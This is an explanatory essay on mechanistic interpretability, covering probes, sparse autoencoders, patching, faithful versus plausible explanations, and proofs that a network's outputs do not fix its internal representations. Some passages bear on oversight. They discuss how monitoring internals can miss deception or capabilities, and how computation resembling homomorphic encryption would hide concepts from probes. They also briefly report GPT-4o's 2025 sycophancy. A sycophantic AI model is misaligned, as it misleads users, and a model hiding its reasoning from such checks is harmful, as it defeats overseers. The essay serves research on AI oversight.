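# Faithful Internal Representations: What Interpretability Research Assumes and Where the Assumption Fails

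## What interpretability assumes about a network's internals

Interpretability is the study of how to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms people can understand. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a very large number of examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but nobody writes the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it.

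One branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to close this gap by reverse engineering. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network, propose what certain patterns in them stand for, and test this by changing the numbers and watching the output. Work on this idea began before the field had its name. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. Researchers have since moved from inspecting single units by hand to using software that extracts millions of candidate patterns at once.

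Interpretability research assumes that what a researcher reads off a network's internals reflects what the network computes. This combines several assumptions, and evidence for one need not support the others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, with core assumptions that often stay implicit.

### One sentence, seen from inside

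A small language model is a network that gives every possible next word a probability. In a hypothetical example, the model receives the words "The keys to the cabinet" and puts most of its probability on "are". This is the right continuation because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Why does the model favor "are"?

The model processes text in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, called its activation for that input. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses four. After "The keys to the cabinet", the second layer produces (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.1). After "The key to the cabinet", it produces (−0.8, −0.1, 1.5, 0.2). Only the first number changes much, so it may be related to whether the subject is singular or plural.

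A probe turns that hunch into a measurement. It is a small classifier that a researcher trains, on many labelled sentences, to read one piece of information from activations. A typical probe takes a weighted sum:

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If training produces $w = (5, 0, 0, 0)$ and $b = 0$, the probe gives the "keys" phrase a 99% chance of being plural and the "key" phrase about 2%.

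Each number in the list belongs to a single unit, or neuron, and many neurons respond to more than one concept. The first neuron here might respond to both plural subjects and French text. Barez and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic if changing it also affects the behaviour tied to both concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look instead for features, which are directions or patterns in activations that they take to stand for one concept each. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of the first to one part of the third, and the further an activation reaches along it, the more strongly the feature is present. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features in this way than it has neurons.

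To find features without knowing in advance what to look for, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and each $f_i$ is the amount of it present. Training pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero while keeping the sum close to $h$. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given $f_i$ is largest and write a label for it, such as "plural subject". They often score the copy, $\hat h$, by its explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that it captures:

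$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the copy is no better than always using the mean activation $\bar h$, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. An SAE is a replacement network, which is any simpler network that researchers read in place of the original. A transcoder is also a replacement network, but it imitates what a part of the network does to its input, while an SAE copies a single activation.

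Because a feature alone does not explain an output, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that they think produces one behaviour. In the example, the circuit might contain one part that carries "plural" from the position of "keys" to the end of the phrase, and another that raises the probability of "are" when the signal arrives.

Patching tests such a proposal. The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves the second layer's activation, then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and overwrites that layer's activation with the saved one. If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", something in those four numbers affects the choice of verb. Overwriting only the first number, replacing 0.9 with −0.8, is a more specific test because the other three numbers stay the same.

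### When a pattern counts as a representation

The word "representation" covers several ideas of different strength, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts into three levels. At the loosest level, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the second level, the information must bear on the system's goals or be in a format that later stages could use. The signals leaving the retina contain an object's identity, for instance, but the brain has to process them much further before that identity is easy to read. At the third level, the system must actually use the information, so the state must have a causal effect on later processing. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since different research needs different ones. Explaining why a network produced an output requires the third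 level.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as a representation if one can consistently decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. In the example, the probe must tell plural from singular, and overwriting the first number must turn "are" into "is". The change must be the expected one because, if the overwrite made the model produce gibberish, the researcher would learn only that the number affects the output somehow.

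Some philosophers also require that a representation be able to misrepresent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry the information, the model uses it, and the activations can misrepresent. For example, patching "plural" into a singular sentence should make the model err as if the subject were plural. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues against the last criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The dispute matters little to experimenters, because a patch that changes the verb in the expected way has already made the network misrepresent its input.

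### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

An explanation can be wrong without its reader being able to tell. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to the model in the example would print "because the subject is plural" whether or not anything in the model tracked subjects.

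Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. The judge would have some reason to be wary of an opaque score, but if it comes with a plausible but false explanation, the judge may feel entitled to rely on it and may answer the defendant's objections with reasons that played no part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case of all. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) extend the worry to AI in general, arguing that false but convincing explanations produce unsupported confidence. A company that finds no sign of deception in a model's activations might well cut short the behavioural tests that would have caught the deception.

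Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer fails too, since a good method has to explain the model's mistakes as well. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted content words more convincing and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

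Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. They argue that an explanation loses information by simplifying, so it must depart from the model's real process on some inputs. Anyone who demands perfect faithfulness can therefore refute every method with a counterexample. This doesn't fully follow, because a simplification might drop only details that make no difference. But they sensibly propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input.

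### Same outputs, same steps

An explanation can predict a model's output without being faithful to what happens inside the model. Suppose one researcher says that the model in the example finds the grammatical subject and copies its number, while another says that it copies the number of the first noun. Both explanations predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and they would agree on a thousand phrases of the same form, even though at most one of them describes what happens inside the model.

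Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs $D$ to the extent that the intermediate values $s_i$ it gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's actual activations $x_i$ on inputs from $D$.

Human explanations are rarely lists of numbers, so researchers need a way to translate between an explanation and a network's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) supplies the mathematics. The explanation is written as an algorithm with its own variables, here a single variable $N$ that is either "singular" or "plural". An alignment map translates activations into values of $N$, for instance by counting $N$ as plural whenever the first number is above zero. The researcher then runs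 the algorithm and the network on one sentence, but sets $N$ and the first number to the values they would have on another sentence. If the algorithm and the network still agree on the verb, the explanation passes that test. The share of such tests it passes is a measure of its faithfulness.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, accept the distinction but see a problem with matching layer by layer. Engineers decide how many layers a network has, and a computation that takes three layers in one design could take one in another, so layers may not correspond to the natural divisions of the computation. Gauderis and colleagues ask instead that an explanation contain enough detail to rebuild each component it covers, to within a chosen tolerance. They think current methods only approximate faithfulness and do not enforce it.

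Jacovi and Goldberg found that many older tests of faithfulness assumed that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A method that gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions must therefore be unfaithful. But if networks can reach the same outputs by different steps, the assumption is false, and both explanations may be correct.

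### Five claims in one assumption

When someone moves from "this is what we found in the activations" to "this is what the network computes", they rely on some or all of these claims:

1. Information found inside a network is information that the network uses.
2. The strength of a signal tracks its importance.
3. One explanation of a behaviour is the right one.
4. An explanation fitted on some inputs holds on others.
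5. A description in words captures what an activation encodes.

The most familiar step is inferring that a network uses the information found in it. The second layer might encode whether the subject is singular or plural as a by-product, while later layers choose the verb form based on something else. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold information relevant to the system's goals, in an easily readable format, and still play no causal role. For this reason, Barez and colleagues class an ordinary probe as descriptive, and count it as mechanistic evidence only once a researcher has used the probe's direction to intervene on the model.

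The claim about strength gets less attention, although common methods build it in. Activations hold more than anyone can inspect, so methods have to prioritize, and they mostly do so by size. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activations vary most. Lampinen and colleagues note that this and several other standard analyses rely on the premise that a signal's share of the variance is a good proxy for its importance. Training gives SAEs a similar bias, because a dictionary entry that captures a lot of variance also removes a lot of copying error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that some popular SAE designs are also built on the assumption that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. But the network's arithmetic doesn't require important features to be strong. In the example, "plural" could be a shift of 0.01 in the fourth number, which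 a large weight in the next layer amplifies.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly argue that a model has one right explanation, an idealised account of its own computation that they call the ur-explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that scientific theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Trained networks also predict new data extremely well, they argue, so their internal structure probably corresponds to structure in the world. They then apply the same reasoning to a researcher's explanation of the network. If that explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass the tests for being representations, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

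This gives some reason to expect an explanation to be approximately true, but much less reason to expect it to be unique, because two different explanations might both predict the activations well and the argument provides no way to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grant that the best explanation depends on what the interpreter already understands and how much precision they need. They could reply that one computation can have many summaries, but a researcher with two conflicting summaries would still need to know which to believe.

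Researchers can't check an explanation on every input, so they usually have to assume that it holds on inputs they haven't tested. Gauderis and colleagues stress that faithfulness is always relative to a distribution of data. For example, the rule that a verb agrees with the first noun works for every phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" but fails on "Near the cabinets the key", where the first noun is plural and the verb should be singular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes prediction on new examples in its definition of a mechanistic explanation, but this leaves open how often researchers produce explanations that meet the definition.

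A network's internals may be hard to describe in words because its concepts need not be ours. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the model's computation depends on it and people could never understand it, however well they were taught. They call the hope that such concepts are few or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and they say that if the weak form is false, the field cannot achieve its aim.

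### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the work on SAEs relied on a view that combines several of these claims, usually stated as the view that networks represent features as directions. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes a weak reading of this view, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak reading well supported. Finding more directions does little to support the strong reading, because a method that looks for directions will return directions.

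Smith then identifies a further premise, monosemanticity, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If this and the strong reading both hold, a large enough catalogue of features is a complete description of the network. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend this view if it were stated explicitly. But he thinks it is implied by how they rank SAE features, which is by how understandable their strongest examples look, and by the proposal to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features.

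Smith's first objection to monosemanticity is that it is unclear what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" may be one concept or a bundle of breeds. A large dictionary can also split a single feature of the network into several. If a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, a big enough SAE could memorise the nine combinations and never find the six original features. Some internal variables also have no meaning outside the procedure they serve. A counter in a program's loop does a simple job, but nobody could work out that job from the inputs on which the counter is high. Smith holds that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, which can differ from one circuit to another.

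Smith challenges the strong reading with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can have knowledge tacitly, in how it is disposed to behave, without any internal item that stands for it. A chess program may choose a move because a search through hundreds of positions favoured it, in which case no single place in the program contains the reason. Similarly, the model in the example might get its verbs right through many small tendencies tied to particular words, without any "plural" direction.

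This matters most when researchers want to use a catalogue of features to show that a model represents nothing worrying. The catalogue would have to be complete, and Smith argues that researchers have no right to assume it is. The weak reading is enough to show that a model does represent something worrying, since that takes only one good example.

### Who relies on the assumption, and who doubts it

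People who want to use interpretability for safety have the most at stake. Barez and colleagues think it is most necessary for jobs such as finding intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, confirming that a model lacks some capability (behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one), and giving guarantees that hold beyond the inputs tested. Confirming that a capability is absent requires something close to Smith's complete catalogue, and guarantees for untested inputs require explanations that still hold on those inputs. Barez and colleagues add that many researchers assume understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

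Madsen and colleagues describe an older dispute that also involves doubt about faithfulness. One camp holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while the other holds that researchers can explain ordinary models after training, even if it is very hard. Madsen and colleagues think neither camp has much evidence for its belief, because building a readable part into a network does not make the rest readable, and an explanation produced after training is not guaranteed to be faithful.

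Optimists reply that researchers have full access to a network's internals. Geiger and colleagues observe that anyone with a network's weights can measure and manipulate it with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain, so experiments can refute false claims about the network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise answers people who say interpretability is impossible by arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persist with a harder subject. This access is a good reason to keep trying, but it falls far short of understanding. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, one can always print out every multiplication that a network performs on an input. The printout is a formal proof that the input gives the output, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network.

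Potts, a co-author of *Causal Abstraction*, also answers other complaints he hears. Some people think analysis is overrated, and he replies that deep causal theories have always led to new techniques eventually. Others say that interpretability has never improved a model, and he cites cases where it did. For example, the discovery of induction heads (parts of a network that continue repeated patterns) led to better designs for other kinds of language model. Some critics cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that scaling up simple methods beats building in human knowledge. Potts replies that studying a model can reveal which simple method will scale, and he gives the history of how language models encode word order as an example.

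These replies address whether interpretability is useful, not whether its explanations are faithful. A researcher can improve a model using a partly wrong account of it, just as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights could help a user.

Potts largely concedes the point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

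## Proofs that behaviour does not fix representation

Even complete knowledge of a network's behaviour would leave open what its activations look like. The proof takes a few lines for a linear network, which does nothing but multiply and add. A linear network with two layers multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ to get a hidden activation $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second table $W_2$ to get its output $y$:

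$$h = W_1 x, \qquad y = W_2 h = W_2 W_1 x$$

Now pick any invertible matrix $G$, meaning one whose effect another matrix, $G^{-1}$, exactly undoes. Replace $W_1$ by $G W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2 G^{-1}$. The new output is

$$W_2 G^{-1} G W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

which equals the old output for every input. The hidden activation, however, has changed from $h$ to $Gh$.

Suppose the network adds two numbers. $W_1$ is the identity, so the hidden layer is a copy of the input, and $W_2 = (1, 1)$, so $y = x_1 + x_2$. Let $G$ multiply the first hidden number by 10 and the second by 0.1. The altered network has

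$$h = (10x_1,\ 0.1x_2), \qquad y = 0.1h_1 + 10h_2 = x_1 + x_2$$

If the inputs are independent and each have variance 1, the two hidden numbers have variances 100 and 0.01. The first input now accounts for 99.99% of the hidden variance (100/100.01), although both inputs affect the output equally.

A researcher who ranks signals by size would conclude that this network makes little use of $x_2$. A replacement network that copied $h_1$ and dropped $h_2$ would have an explained variance of 0.9999, but the output would lose half its variation if the second layer used this copy. Patching can show that the output depends on $h_2$, because overwriting $h_2$ with its value from another input changes the output by exactly the difference in $x_2$. But a researcher must first choose to patch $h_2$, and as Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually choose their targets with tools such as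 principal component analysis, which would rank $h_2$ last.

Other choices of $G$ change what each neuron computes. If $G$ rotates the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the first neuron holds $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the second holds $(x_2 - x_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the output is $\sqrt{2}\,h_1$. The first layer now adds the inputs, and the output does not depend on the second neuron. In the original network, each neuron held one input and the second layer added them. Neuron-by-neuron descriptions of the two networks would therefore give different accounts of how they add, although no test of their outputs could distinguish the networks.

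The same hidden layer can also serve different functions. Changing $W_2$ to $(1, -1)$ turns addition into subtraction and leaves every hidden activation unchanged.

Most real networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU rules out most choices of $G$, including the rotation, but still allows any rescaling by positive numbers, because $\text{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\text{ReLU}(z)$. The example with 99.99% of the variance therefore works in ReLU networks too.

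### Conditions that restore the link

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula that describes every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They then worked out how much the hidden activations can differ between these solutions. They mainly measured this with the similarity structure, a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. Rotating or reflecting all the activations together doesn't change this table, but stretching them unevenly, as in the example above, does.

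If a network only has to reach low training error, its hidden representations can have almost any similarity structure. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues used a network that had to place items in a hierarchy, a tree in which each item belongs to certain branches. They chose weights so that the hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still placed every item correctly, but the similarities between its representations of the items were no longer related to the tree.

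They then added further requirements, to see which of them would force the similarity structure to follow from the training data alone:

| Requirement, besides the lowest training error | Fixes the similarity structure? |
|---|---|
| Low error on new data | No |
| Robustness to noise in the inputs | No |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest possible sum of squared weights | Yes |

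The two negative results are not very surprising, because two networks that compute the same function give the same outputs on new inputs and on noisy ones, however much they differ inside. Neither test can therefore distinguish them. Noise in the weights can, because it enters each layer separately. In the lopsided adding network, the second layer multiplies $h_2$ by 10, so a small disturbance in $h_2$ becomes a large one in the output.

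The sum of the squared weights roughly measures this fragility. It is about 200 for the lopsided network and 4 for the original. The lowest possible value is about 2.8, which a network reaches only if its hidden layer holds the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and nothing else. A probe could not recover either input exactly from that hidden layer.

The assumption that a signal's strength tracks its importance is correct in networks with the smallest weights, at least when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Braun and colleagues' formula implies that the more a hidden direction contributes to the output, the more variance it has. But the formula still allows any rotation, so it gives no reason to expect an individual neuron to represent anything.

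Ignoring the kind of solution can mislead researchers who compare networks. Braun and colleagues took the weights of several networks on random walks among perfect solutions, then used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended mainly on which of these requirements the two networks met, and much less on whether they computed the same function. They also trained a linear decoder on one network's hidden layer at the start of its random walk, and the decoder soon failed even though the network's outputs never changed.

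To test whether these results extend to nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. This result is weaker than the linear proof because it covers only the training images. But changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs exactly, such as rescaling neurons or adding useless ones, also scrambled the similarity structure. Networks altered in these ways lost accuracy faster when noise was added to their weights, which fits the linear theory.

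### Computing on encrypted data

In the adding network, the inputs are still easy to find once someone looks at small signals. Lampinen and colleagues describe a far more extreme case, homomorphic encryption. Ordinary encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Homomorphic encryption also lets a computer without the key calculate with the scrambled data and get a scrambled version of the right answer.

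A toy scheme shows how this is possible. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 5 becomes 26. A computer that is given only 27 and 26 multiplies them to get 702, which leaves a remainder of 9. Decrypting 9 means raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder, which gives 15, the product of 3 and 5. The computer has done the multiplication without 3, 5 or 15 ever appearing in its memory.

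This toy handles only multiplication and is easy to crack. Full schemes can run any calculation built from additions and multiplications, with keys too hard to guess. Each intermediate result decrypts to the corresponding step of the ordinary calculation, so a researcher with the key could follow the whole computation. Without the key, a researcher using an ordinary probe would see only noise. Failing to find a concept in a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, unless there is some reason to expect a readable format.

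Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the slowness of homomorphic encryption, which rules it out for many practical uses, may hint at the kind of constraint that pushes learned systems towards simpler formats. This is only a hint, because a format can be hard for people to read without requiring nearly as much computation as homomorphic encryption.

A more powerful decoder can help with a difficult format, but one that is powerful enough can also find things that aren't there.

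### How any algorithm can fit any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a strong version of the claim that behaviour does not fix representation. Their proof applies to causal abstraction, which compares an algorithm with a network by changing the internal values of both.

One of their test cases is a puzzle from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm uses two internal variables, $B_1$ for whether the objects in the first pair are identical and $B_2$ for whether those in the second pair are, and answers "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree.

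In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small hand-built network that implements this algorithm. Two of its neurons compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero if $x_1 = x_2$, and otherwise exactly one is positive, so one can read $B_1$ by checking whether the two neurons are equal. Trained networks are seldom this easy to read. An earlier experiment on a network trained on this puzzle found no group of neurons that played the role of $B_1$, but found the variable after rotating the activations.

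That rotation is an example of an alignment map. In the version Sutter and colleagues study, the map $\phi$ is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation into an equally long list of new numbers. Some of these stand for $B_1$, some for $B_2$, and the rest for nothing. To make a swap, a researcher applies $\phi$ to the activations for a base input and a source input, takes the numbers for $B_1$ from the source and the rest from the base, and converts the mixture back into an activation:

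$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_{B_1},\ [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Researchers make the same swap in the algorithm. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. They usually train $\phi$ to maximise this accuracy, then measure it on held-out swaps.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, one that gives a perfect score always exists under five conditions:

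1. The possible inputs can form a list, even an endless one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the hidden state determines the input.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer, in the sense that some activation there makes the network give it.
4. The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one to spare in each layer.
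5. Without any swaps, the network already gives the same answers as the algorithm.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1. The third can fail in principle, but they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

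The proof constructs $\phi$ one layer at a time. The inputs form a list, so the activations they produce do too, and there are far more real numbers than any list can contain. The proof can therefore give each activation a code in which every number is unique to that activation. Each number then identifies the entire input, and so determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.

On an ordinary input, $\phi^{-1}$ turns the code back into the original activation and the network behaves as usual. A swap usually creates a mixed code that no ordinary input would produce, with one number from the source and the rest from the base. We are still free to choose which activation $\phi^{-1}$ returns for this code. The mixed code identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third condition, some activation makes the network produce that output, and so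 do all activations close enough to it. There are enough of these to assign a different unused one to each mixed code, which keeps $\phi$ invertible. The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every swap.

In effect, the map computes the algorithm's answer and then selects an activation that leads to it. The network performs only the final step, from activation to answer.

A silly algorithm for choosing the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" records whether the nearest noun is singular or plural and whether the two nouns differ in number, then reverses the first value if they differ. "Cabinet" is singular and the nouns differ, so the verb is plural. The algorithm always gives the right verb for phrases of this form, though presumably no language model works this way. Yet for any network that meets the conditions, some alignment map would make this algorithm pass every test,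 and another map would do the same for the sensible algorithm that finds the subject.

### Searching for such maps in practice

A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, with nonlinear maps made from a small invertible neural network.

The network for the puzzle with two pairs had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, accuracy for the natural algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps it was nearly perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps could therefore mistake the drop for evidence about where the network stores $B_1$ and $B_2$. The most complex maps even scored above 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

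For one algorithm, which copies the first object forward and does all the comparing at the end, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The maps also failed to fit their 1.28 million training swaps, but when Sutter and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 swaps, a nonlinear map fitted more than 99% of them. They conclude that the map was probably too small for the complicated function in their proof.

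One experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With nonlinear maps, the accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

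These models had learned nothing and could not do the task, so they didn't meet the theorem's fifth condition. The ability to pick the right name must have come from the map, which had been trained on a million swaps. Only the two larger fully trained models had learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the smaller ones, though less accurately.

### Which maps explain anything

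The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't send each mixed code to a separately chosen activation, so the proof no longer works. The experiments also suggest that linear maps are sensitive to what a network has learned. The largest Pythia model began to get the names right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, but the linear map's accuracy rose with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end. Nonlinear maps with one or two layers also became perfect during training. Perfect accuracy with a very complex map is therefore weak evidence about the network, but the complexity needed to reach that accuracy does seem informative.

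Sutter and colleagues also tested two networks that they had trained to follow a known algorithm. Both had to compute the same logical formula, which one can write in two ways:

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) = b \wedge (a \vee c)$$

The left side suggests an algorithm that stores $a \wedge b$ and $b \wedge c$, and the right side suggests one that stores $b$ and $a \vee c$. In the layer where each network stored its variables, linear maps scored almost 100% for the algorithm the network followed and about 65% to 75% for the other. Nonlinear maps scored close to 100% for both. This is good evidence that linear maps can be used to distinguish a right explanation from a wrong one. But the test was easy, because training had forced each variable into a fixed set of neurons, where a linear map was almost certain to find it.

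If we allow only linear maps, we assume that networks store their variables linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time, storing each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length. Several symbols can then lie along one line at different scales, and no rotation separates them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a variable of an algorithm nonlinearly, though this may be partly because most researchers search only with linear tools.

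The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that linear maps may miss what a network does, while unrestricted maps make every explanation succeed, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing something in between. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps based on the evidence from Pythia but say they can't justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps may do part of the task themselves.

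Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its implications. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition almost any physical object carries out any computation. They argue that a network that passes every interchange test implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because anyone who had the map could control the network's answers through the algorithm's variables. But they think some claims of this kind are true and still explain little.

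For Geiger and colleagues, a mapping is explanatory if it helps predict what the network will do in untested cases, including after further training. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with pairs of shapes and faces. If the child really works out $B_1$ and $B_2$, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or at least too broad. A map that depends on patterns foreign to how the system works is unlikely to support such predictions, while one that uses the system's own way of storing information should do better. Geiger and colleagues think this partly justifies linear maps, because later parts of a network can easily read information in a linear format.

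Sutter and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to the test this account requires. They repeated the language task with different names in the training swaps and the test swaps. The map for the randomly initialised model now failed, so its earlier 100% had depended on the names used in training. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well. This is probably the best reply to the theorem for trained networks, because it distinguishes a network that has learned something from one that has not. But they tried only one algorithm on this task, so the result doesn't show that a wrong algorithm would have failed on the trained model.

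The account by Geiger and colleagues also gives little guidance when two algorithms predict new cases equally well. They argue that the simpler one is the better choice, since networks seem to learn in ways that favor compact solutions. This is a plausible claim about training, but the theorem neither supports nor contradicts it. They also expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task, so researchers would have to find them case by case.

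### What the proofs leave open

These results show that such cases are possible, but not that ordinary training produces lopsided hidden layers, elephants or encrypted activations. Researchers had to construct each case deliberately. Braun and colleagues say that their analysis ignores how a network would arrive at a given solution. They also note much work suggesting that the usual training procedure favors some solutions over others even when all fit the data. Their own digit network started from small random weights, and its similarity structure matched the task before they altered the network.

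Common training methods may well favour the readable solutions. Weight decay, for instance, penalises large weights, and small weights were one of the conditions that tied representation to function in the linear case. But Braun and colleagues regard this preference as a bias of some training methods that researchers need to demonstrate before relying on it. Their proof that small weights are enough to tie the two together covers only two-layer linear networks, and nobody has a comparable description of all the solutions available to a large language model.

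The best sign that training narrows the range of representations a network might learn is that separately trained networks often end up with similar activations. Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The hopeful one is that there are limits on which solutions a network can compute efficiently or learn at all, so different networks arrive at the same ones. The other is that the networks share only their simplest features, which dominate the usual measures of similarity, while the rest of what they compute differs. Lampinen and colleagues have measured simple features dominating in this way in small trained networks, so a close match between two networks doesn't show that researchers have found everything either one uses.

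## Small networks whose function is fully known

Researchers built the strange solutions by hand, but ordinary training has also produced internals that would mislead a careful reader. This has happened in several networks so small that researchers know exactly what they compute. Such networks are the easiest to check because researchers can compare their internals with a known answer.

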